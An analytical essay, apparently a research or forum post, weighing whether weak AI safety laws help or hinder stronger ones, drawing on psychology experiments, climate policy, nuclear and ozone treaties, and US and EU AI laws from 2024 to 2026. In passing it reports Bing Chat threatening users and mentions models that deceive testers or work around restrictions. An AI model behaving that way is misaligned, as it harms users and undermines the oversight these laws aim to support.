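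Dickens looked briefly at the evidence and found it inconclusive. Some weak rules he thought of were followed by strong ones, and others weren't. Even where a strong rule followed, a change in public attitudes might have caused both. He still favours weak laws, because a ban on superintelligent AI would need regulators who know which companies can build it, and that monitoring has to be set up first. Tests for dangerous abilities could also later trigger an order to shut a model down.

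Dickens would still rather campaign for strong laws, because weak ones are unlikely to prevent extinction alone and there may not be time for both. But a campaign group loses very little by endorsing a weak bill if no stronger bill is competing with it. One reader replied that a weak measure can also make a strong one less likely abroad. Dickens regards export controls on chips as close to a "free win", while the reader thinks they damage the prospects for international cooperation on AI.

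### How much there is to lose

The danger from complacency depends on how likely the strong law already was. In an example with invented figures, a strong law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points and a weak one by half a point. The strong law has a 20% chance of passing in time, so it reduces the risk by 2 points on average. Passing the weak law first does net harm only if the strong law's chance then falls below about 16%. If the chance instead rises to 25%, that increase reduces the risk slightly more than the weak law does directly.

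If the strong law had less than a 5% chance to begin with, complacency can't make the weak law harmful, because the half point the weak law provides is worth more than losing that chance entirely. People who expect almost nothing from governments therefore have little reason to oppose weak laws on this ground, though people who think a strong law is within reach should worry about complacency.

### Experiments on small steps

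Psychologists have tested for a "foot-in-the-door effect", in which agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly sign telling people to drive carefully. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject.

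Later results were much weaker. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues combined 15 years of such experiments and found a small effect overall. In nearly half of the studies, the first request made no difference or made people less willing. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, so the first request explained about 3% of the variation in people's answers. The opposite tactic, asking for far too much and then for less, worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.15. Neither figure is a good guide to legislatures, where lobbyists and elections matter more than a wish to be consistent.

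Research on climate policy comes closer to the complacency claim. After the Fukushima accident, Japan encouraged people to save electricity. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there about raising a tax on carbon emissions, and half of them first ticked off the energy-saving steps they took. Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, reports that this half was about 13% less likely to support the tax. Werfel later gave the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't seen it, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against the tax the most.

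A checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect. Werfel's explanation is that people have to feel they have done enough before their support drops. A token AI law might be too small to make anyone feel that way, while a moderate one might be large enough. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar loss of support among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, after some of them had read about the importance of individual action.

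In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested something closer to a choice between a weak law and a strong one. They asked people to imagine being policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In a group of 201 people, some could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% of them chose it. The others could also choose a "nudge", a rule that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. They could have chosen both, but only 55% of them chose the tax.

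In a larger experiment, the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but a nudge about pensions left it at 44%, so people weren't just reluctant to pass two policies at once. The effect also appeared among people with policy training. In a survey of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy, support for the tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the nudge first.

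In the last experiment, 60% of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax, compared with 72% when the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Campaigners for a weak AI law might therefore avoid most of the harm by admitting that it is weak. They will be tempted not to admit this, because a bill sounds more worth passing if it solves the problem.

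These studies measured what people said in a survey, often minutes after reading about a policy. A carbon tax also differs from an AI law in who pays. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and does so only when the policy seems to put costs on individuals rather than industry. Most AI safety laws put their costs on a few rich companies. Dickens adds that the public already supports strong rules but politicians still need persuading. Voter complacency may therefore be a smaller problem for AI than for climate change.

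### Climate laws that became stricter

In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) develop the stepping-stone claim with examples from Germany and California. Starting from the theory of the second best, they argue that if governments can't yet pass the ideal policy, they can pass one that removes an obstacle to it. The obstacles include high costs, opposition from the industries that would pay, officials' lack of expertise, and the fear that other countries will do nothing.

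In the early 2000s, California and Germany both aimed to get 20% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2020. By the end of the decade California had raised its target to 33% and Germany to 30%, and in 2015 California set a new one of 50% by 2030. The 2017 working paper *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* describes how the early policies may have helped. Subsidies created a market in which solar power became cheaper. They also created companies that wanted more such policies, and in 2010 these companies helped defeat a ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed California's climate rules. The German environment ministry knew little about energy policy when it first took on renewables, and learned by administering a modest early law.

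The same process can create new opponents. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies resist a stricter carbon price because it would replace their subsidies. They call this a "bad lock-in". They also admit it is very hard to prove that an early policy caused a later one. Because they chose two of the world's leaders on climate policy, their examples can't show how often a modest start fails to lead to stronger policy.

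Montfort et al. (2023) surveyed Swiss voters just before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law and found that people who thought earlier policies had worked were more supportive of higher carbon prices. Voters then narrowly rejected the law, so satisfaction with earlier policies was not enough to pass it.

The most helpful part of this story was that solar power became cheaper as governments promoted it, which lowered the cost of stricter targets. AI has no equivalent. If AI keeps improving, a strict limit will cost companies more profit, and they will have more money to fight it. A weak law could still create a group with an interest in stronger rules, such as firms that audit models. Those firms would probably lobby for more audits, but they might oppose a ban on the models they are paid to audit.

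### Two treaties

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground, most of them after the treaty. President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support for the treaty. The treaty also greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and the protest movement shrank. Governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

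The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is probably the best historical example of complacency, but it isn't clear that it prevented a complete ban. The negotiators had tried for a complete ban and failed because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Without the partial treaty, the two countries might well have gone on testing in the open air.

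The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on gases that destroy the ozone layer, also began as a partial measure. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main ones by 1999, but scientists soon found that this was too little. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. They have since added other gases, most recently in 2016.

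The Montreal Protocol was easier to strengthen because it required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years and let members tighten the limits on gases already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Scientists also kept measuring the damage, so people stayed aware of the problem, whereas the test ban ended the part of nuclear testing that people noticed. Circumstances outside the treaty helped too, because chemical companies had substitutes to sell and some stood to gain from a faster phase-out.

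AI laws can include similar reviews. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. But only the legislature can make those changes. AI companies also have no substitute for superintelligence that they would rather sell.

### AI laws from 2024 to 2026

The American sequence began with a fairly strong bill. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. It was the strongest AI safety bill any state legislature had passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He used the complacency argument, saying that because the bill covered only the largest models, it could give the public "a false sense of security".

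In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concluded that campaigners had tried too much too early. Their warnings about future dangers had immediate drawbacks and no visible benefits, and they lost credibility when some of the dangers seemed slow to appear. SB 1047's opponents also got to know each other and learned which arguments worked. He didn't think the campaigners had made a comprehensive law by 2028 much more likely. He thought they would have done better to focus on government institutes that test AI, which had gained expertise and respect without making many enemies.

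Unlike the usual claim about complacency, his argument is that a failed attempt at a strong law used up political will. He accepts that this is less persuasive if AI could become dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters first. AI safety institutes are also less secure than they look. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and changed its priorities.

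Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and leave employees free to report dangers. It doesn't require outside audits. The opponents Leicht described remained, but they didn't stop this weaker bill. This resembles the tactic of asking for too much and then for less, although a report by experts Newsom appointed after the veto also helped the bill.

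New York's RAISE Act shows how a weak law can limit the next one. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to drop that prohibition and bring the bill close to California's SB 53. The final version is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and it creates a new oversight office. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed the stronger version, or she might have vetoed it.

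Federal politicians tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then.

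In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that combined pre-emption with stronger safety rules. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, which SB 53 doesn't require, but it would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

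Pahle and colleagues describe how a patchwork of state rules can hamper business until a higher level of government replaces it with one standard. The draft fits that pattern and shows its risk. A federal law that is slightly stronger than the state laws could still do harm if it forbids states to go further while AI advances quickly. Such a law blocks stronger state laws more directly than complacency does, because it makes them illegal even if voters and legislators want them. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

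The EU started with a much broader law, the AI Act, and then postponed part of it. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Industry had complained about the burden, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Leicht had warned in 2024 that the act had used up much political goodwill.

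So far, the sequence fits the stepping-stone claim slightly better than the complacency claim. Legislators stayed interested after SB 53, as New York passed a similar law within three months and the federal draft went further on audits. Where strong rules failed or were delayed, the cause was usually opposition from industry and its allies rather than public complacency. But the rules have spread more than they have tightened. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, no American state had gone far beyond SB 53, and the federal draft has not become law. AI also became much more capable in these years, which might have led to the same bills without SB 53. The Montreal Protocol's first major strengthening came after three years, so it is too early to say that progress beyond SB 53 has stalled.

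### Would a warning shot change policy?

People who hope for stronger laws often expect a warning shot, such as an AI accident, to prompt them. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments would waste it. In early 2021, he had advised people to treat the COVID pandemic as a practice run. Whatever its cause, the pandemic gave governments an obvious reason to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and few people would lose money from a ban. Nearly two years later, he saw almost no progress. He doubts that governments would stop one of the most profitable technologies in the world after an AI accident when they didn't stop a small, unprofitable field after tens of millions of deaths.

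Kokotajlo replied that COVID is only one example, and that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Another participant pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread very slowly even though many countries had strong reasons to want them. A third recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, which concluded that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Sandberg's conclusion supports Soares's argument, since nearly every government wants AI.

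On a second forum, critics of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* listed government successes such as fixing the year 2000 computer bug and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AGI would be harder than anything governments have achieved. One experienced campaigner thought people were judging too soon, because activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major law.

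In May 2025 the US government did restrict funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is some evidence against Soares, but the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only that government's funding. AI developers may move too fast for governments to take five years to respond.

American drug law is a better example for his critics. A 1906 law banned false labels but didn't require companies to test medicines for safety. In 1937 a company sold a new drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a stronger bill since 1933 and passed it within a year of the deaths. The weak law hadn't prevented the accident, but it had created an agency that could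 trace the bottles and explain what had gone wrong.

This suggests that a warning shot works best when somebody has prepared for it. The forecaster Eli Lifland, replying to So8res, estimated a 75% chance of a warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, and a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out. He gave such a plan only a 5% chance of making the difference between doom and a good future. The product is about 0.66%, which he considered high for a single way of reducing AI risk.

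A weak law could change several of those numbers. If it raised the chance of noticing a warning shot to 90% and the chance of having enough influence to 50%, the total would rise to about 1.1%. If it instead made people complacent and cut the chance of having enough influence to 15%, the total would fall to about 0.28%. These changes are invented, but they show why it matters whether a law exposes incidents or merely makes people feel safe.

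SB 53 may do less to expose serious incidents than its supporters hope. Companies report them to a state office, but the law keeps the reports out of public records, and the office will publish only an anonymous annual summary. Officials could therefore learn of a frightening incident without voters hearing about it. Dickens is also cautious about incident reporting, because there may be no incident to report until it is too late. Protection for employees who go public may be more useful, since they can explain to outsiders why an incident matters.

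The researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah both replied to Soares that they expect a warning shot to mainly affect AI companies, which might put more work into alignment. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but gave an 80% chance that, if one happened, it would lead to more resources for alignment and more caution. If they are right, a warning shot could be useful even if no law followed.

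### Officials who see the power but not the danger

Governments could also react to a warning by racing to build AI first. One forum commenter said governments see AI as a gun that also produces money. In this comparison, they want to own the biggest gun and keep it away from enemies, but don't consider that it might go off on its own. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant found it encouraging that the US government treats AI as a matter of national security. Another, quanticle, asked what good that would do if the government responded by building an uncontrollable system before China did.

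*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It material accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a related problem. Many policymakers in Washington assume that the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will deal with the risk. Politicians who talk about winning the race assume that engineers will make the winning system safe. A weak law could make each side rely more on the other. Companies could point to the law as proof that somebody is supervising them, and officials could point to the companies' published safety plans.

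The Trump administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model gives this worry some support, because it focused on security and early government access. The response did come within weeks, which counts against the idea that governments ignore warnings.

The kind of information a weak law requires companies to report may therefore matter as much as whether it requires any reporting. A test showing that a model can break into foreign networks gives an official reason to fear an enemy having it and to want it for his own government. Evidence that a model deceived its testers or worked around its restrictions gives him much less reason to rush to build one, because the first country to build such a system may be the first to lose control of it.

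## The case that imperfect regulation is still better than none

Supporters of flawed AI laws usually accept that regulation can backfire, but many think their opponents wrongly compare those laws with an alternative nobody is offering.

### What replaces a rejected bill

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) is puzzled by writers who think AI could kill thousands or millions of people and want targeted rules to prevent that, but oppose actual bills containing such rules. He has in mind Kevin Frazier, who opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who opposed California's SB 1047. Salib is himself sceptical of AI regulation in general.

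Frazier had four main objections to the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Its penalties of $10 million to $30 million might be too small to worry large companies and too heavy for small ones. The state's attorney general has limited resources and might use them badly. Terms like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" are vague, and there may be too few independent auditors. Salib replied that these objections apply to almost any law. All laws contain some vague terms, all regulators have limited budgets, and the same fine hurts a small company more than a large one.

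He also thinks the bill dealt with these problems better than most. It applied only to companies that spend at least $100 million on training, it didn't allow private lawsuits, and it let companies choose their own precautions. He thinks the average AI bill is horrible, so Congress would probably produce something worse if it produced anything.

Later events mostly support Salib. California had no comparable law for a year after the veto of SB 1047, and both California and New York ended up with weaker laws than the bills he defended. He also expected states to copy each other's laws instead of writing incompatible ones, and New York's final version stayed close to California's. But he expected no federal action on AI safety soon, and within a year the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

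Ball answers that a law can do more harm than its drafting faults suggest. Wiblin reports that Ball fears we could adopt the wrong rules too early and "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". Unlike a list of vague terms, that risk is a reason to think a law could be worse than none. Salib assumes that the bills on offer would do some good. This is plausible for bills that mainly make companies write and follow their own safety plans, and Ball himself supports transparency requirements. It is much less obvious for a licensing law that limits who may build AI.

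### "Not enough" and "worse than nothing"

Some people think that half measures in AI safety achieve very little, but not that they do harm. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They say that people who understood an AI well enough could build it to tolerate some errors. But they still expect a partly aligned AI to be catastrophic, because an AI might behave well 95% of the time today for reasons that won't lead to a good outcome for humanity later.

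They don't think slow progress would solve this. Researchers could learn a lot from weak AIs, but the first AI powerful enough to put humanity past the point of no return would differ from them in many important ways. Handling all those differences in advance would be hard even in a mature science, and they compare today's AI research to alchemy.

This is a claim about alignment, but people often say something similar about regulation. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80% without regulation and 10% with full regulation. A weak law that leaves the chance at 80% is not enough, but one that raises it to 85% is worse than nothing. When no stronger law is available, only the increase in risk is a reason to vote against the weak one.

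Yudkowsky and Soares's view therefore does not directly support the argument against partial regulation. It even conflicts with the near-miss version of that argument, in which an almost-aligned AI causes more suffering than a badly misaligned one.

Even if steps toward preventing a catastrophe bring no benefit until enough of them are taken, a partial law might be enough when no one knows how many are needed. Suppose the number needed is between one and ten, with each number equally likely. A law that achieves three steps then has a 30% chance of being enough. Someone who is sure that at least nine are needed would give it no chance, but even an insufficient law does harm only if it has some further effect, such as making a sufficient law less likely.

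### How dangerous is it to do nothing?

In the debate under Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo complained that critics kept telling supporters of AI regulation that it often stifles progress or ends in capture, which they already knew. Supporters want to try it anyway because they think worlds that don't regulate AGI are "even more doomed".

Ngo distrusts arguments of this form. Borrowing from the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, he argues that people who think everything is doomed should try not to make things worse. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so its best hope is that they are wrong. In that case, nobody should want them to take large risks on everyone else's behalf.

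An invented example shows when Garrabrant's advice is sound. On a pessimistic theory, the risk of catastrophe is 95% without strong regulation and 90% with it. On an optimistic theory, the risk is 10% without regulation and 20% with it, because governments might abuse their new powers or do worse alignment work than companies. Someone who gives the pessimistic theory a 60% chance should expect regulation to raise the risk by 1 percentage point (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5), even though they think catastrophe is likely. But if regulation would cut the risk to 75% on the pessimistic theory, it would lower the overall risk by 8 points. The advice therefore applies best to people who think regulation would barely help even if they are right about the danger.

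Kokotajlo replied that he had said regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible. He argued that Ngo's standard would rule out many sensible things, such as operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. The comparison works only if the diagnosis is right. An operation that kills 30% of patients makes sense for someone with an 80% chance of dying without it, but not for someone whose chance is 10%. Ngo used almost the same figures to explain why people worried about AI were ceasing to be natural allies. Those who put the risk at 10% have much more to lose from a drastic remedy than those who put it above 80%. AGI regulators also have no record of earlier attempts to learn from, as surgeons do.

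The two disagreed less about modest laws. Kokotajlo said that if he could address the whole world, he wouldn't call for more AI regulation in general. He wanted specific rules that he thought would work, and he worried about how governments would carry them out. He recalled telling Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome and that this made him question whether their work was helping. Garrabrant's warning is about large gambles that some people take without the consent of others. A duty to publish test results is hardly such a gamble, but a company that builds AGI with no outside supervision may be taking one.

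Another participant said that nearly all the AI policy people he dealt with had considered how capture could make regulation harmful. Ngo accepted that they could name the obvious ways this could happen, but said he hadn't seen anyone analyse the problem in a paper or even a blog post. This exchange took place in April 2024, before Laufer and colleagues published their model of weak standards.

The danger of doing nothing also depends on how well companies would behave without regulation. The commenter cousin_it mocked the idea that because politicians think only of their own borders and terms, governments can't handle existential risk and should leave it to firms that think only of the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the distant future, because it affects what their assets are worth today. For example, a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in his last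 season, since that would lower the price of the farm.

This works for soil because the buyer bears the loss, but most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of the company. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of killing everyone. Its owners lose $10 billion in expected value, and a profitable model might easily earn them more than that. The expected loss to everyone else is about 80 million lives. Tabarrok agreed that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but he doubted that governments would reliably improve them.

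Rudi C disagreed with Kokotajlo about the word "doomed". He would prefer human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state, so a high risk of extinction wouldn't by itself convince him that an unregulated world is worse.

### Rules that produce information

Another defence of imperfect laws is that governments can learn from them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years; that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do; that a technology with large military uses will eventually get some government oversight; and that competent institutions take years to build. If all this is true, a country that does nothing about AI now will still regulate it eventually, but probably badly and in a hurry.

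Preparation can take companies little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have made about five companies send the government one email every few months. They think the government should spend almost unlimited money on measures like this, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense. That reasoning fails for any measure that is just as likely to do harm, and they tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures.

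Less than two months after Winter and Bullock's essay appeared, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's models because it had no law designed for the purpose. This was roughly the kind of improvised response they had warned about.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to people who want strong evidence of danger before governments act. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. It argues that ignorance about AI's risks can justify postponing substantive rules but makes process rules more urgent, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

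Companies have reasons not to produce evidence about AI risks voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help, such as registering models, reporting incidents and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven governments they examined let courts make that comparison.

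Such information is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a strict rule gains 10 units if it is dangerous but loses 6 if it is safe. A government that knows nothing more should pass the rule, for an average gain of 2. With perfect reports, it would pass the rule only when AI was dangerous, and the average gain would rise to 5. With reports that were right 80% of the time, the average gain would be 3.4. Reports that were right only 60% of the time would not help, because the government would do best to pass the rule whatever they showed.

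Information can also do harm if officials use it badly, for example by racing to build a system because its power impressed them. Casper and colleagues consider a different worry, that process rules will gradually lead to strict ones. They reply that strict rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer to companies that fear unjustified rules, but it assumes that policymakers draw the right conclusion from the evidence. Process rules also share the other problems of partial regulation. For example, a compulsory risk assessment takes up safety staff's time, as in 1a3orn's story about the engineer.

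Winter and Bullock accept much of the case against partial regulation. They think attempts to deal with poorly understood risks have often produced ineffective or counterproductive laws that proved hard to change. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Another is SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency update such definitions, though this gives officials some of the discretion Patel fears they would abuse. Their essay is therefore a defence of preparing to regulate, and it supports only some of the laws that critics call too weak.

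### Stories about backfiring

Salib's complaint about objections that fit any law also applies to many stories in which regulation backfires, because doing nothing can backfire too. Suppose a country passes no AI law. A company hides several small accidents, a larger one kills thousands of people, and a frightened legislature passes a ban so crude that developers move abroad. The outcome is much like the one in 1a3orn's story about an American ban, but the cause is too little early regulation.

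To show that a law does net harm, a critic has to estimate how likely the predicted chain of events is and how much harm it would do. If the chain has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole chain has about a 17% chance. If the law also directly cuts the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, the completed chain would have to add about 3 percentage points to that risk to cancel the benefit.

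*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a forum essay, favours relying on simpler and more robust arguments. This preference would presumably count against arguments that regulation will backfire if they involve many steps, but some involve very few. For example, it takes only two steps for a law to slow a careful developer and let a careless one win.

### Cluelessness

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes a simple form of the difficulty of judging an action by all its effects from a complex one. In the simple form, someone might stop to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have. A descendant of one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But walking past might equally well have led to the dictator, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other.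 The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so the decision can rest on the immediate benefit.

In complex cases, people have reasons to expect large indirect benefits and different reasons to expect large indirect harms, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. Foreign aid might also make governments less likely to provide health care themselves. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. Greaves mentions large government policies as another case.

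Partial AI regulation fits this description. In the invented example from the discussion of complacency, a weak law cuts the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and a strong law would cut it by 10 points. If the weak law could raise or lower the strong law's chance of passing by up to 10 percentage points, its total effect could range from adding half a point of risk to removing one and a half points. The middle of that range favours the weak law, but relying on it requires a reason to trust the middle over the rest of the range.

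Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person in this position should hold a whole set of probabilities instead of one. The law is better under some of these probabilities and worse under others. One rule would then permit both choices, and another would permit neither. She finds a third more promising, on which it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. That would explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable. But she isn't sure how deep the problem goes, since choosing a job or a degree has the same structure and most people manage to make those choices. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

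DiGiovanni (2026) goes further than Greaves in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that summarises his version of the argument. He argues that preferring one action for its total effects on everyone requires a reason to think that an ideal reasoner would rate it higher. In his view, people understand those effects too poorly to have such a reason, partly because they are unaware of many possibilities, so they can't justify preferring any action on those grounds. They can still be guided by honesty or compassion. He rejects the reply that unknown effects cancel out, because each newly discovered effect changes what people should expect from the rest, which leaves no reason to assume an exact balance.

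Ngo has objected that people also lack precise models in much simpler decisions, where nobody thinks they are clueless. DiGiovanni replies that in those cases the answer doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that the line between such cases and those that call for suspending judgment is unclear.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill call it "overly pessimistic" to insist that funding AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They admit that the probabilities are partly arbitrary, but think reasonable ones still favour funding it. Their example is mainly safety research, though, and Byrnes thinks it is harder to tell whether governance work does more good than harm.

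Cluelessness weakens both sides of the dispute over partial regulation, because someone who has no idea what a law's total effects would be can't say whether it is better or worse than none. It doesn't favour leaving AI alone either, since the effects of doing that are also unknown.

But the problem is more severe for some versions of the argument than for others. DiGiovanni allows people to trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. Claims about whether survivors or an uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering over millions of years fail both conditions badly. Claims about the next decade do better, because researchers can count how many AI projects leave a country after it passes a law, or check whether companies cut their safety staff. Such evidence can show whether a law is failing at what it was meant to do, though it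 can't settle the law's effect on the distant future.
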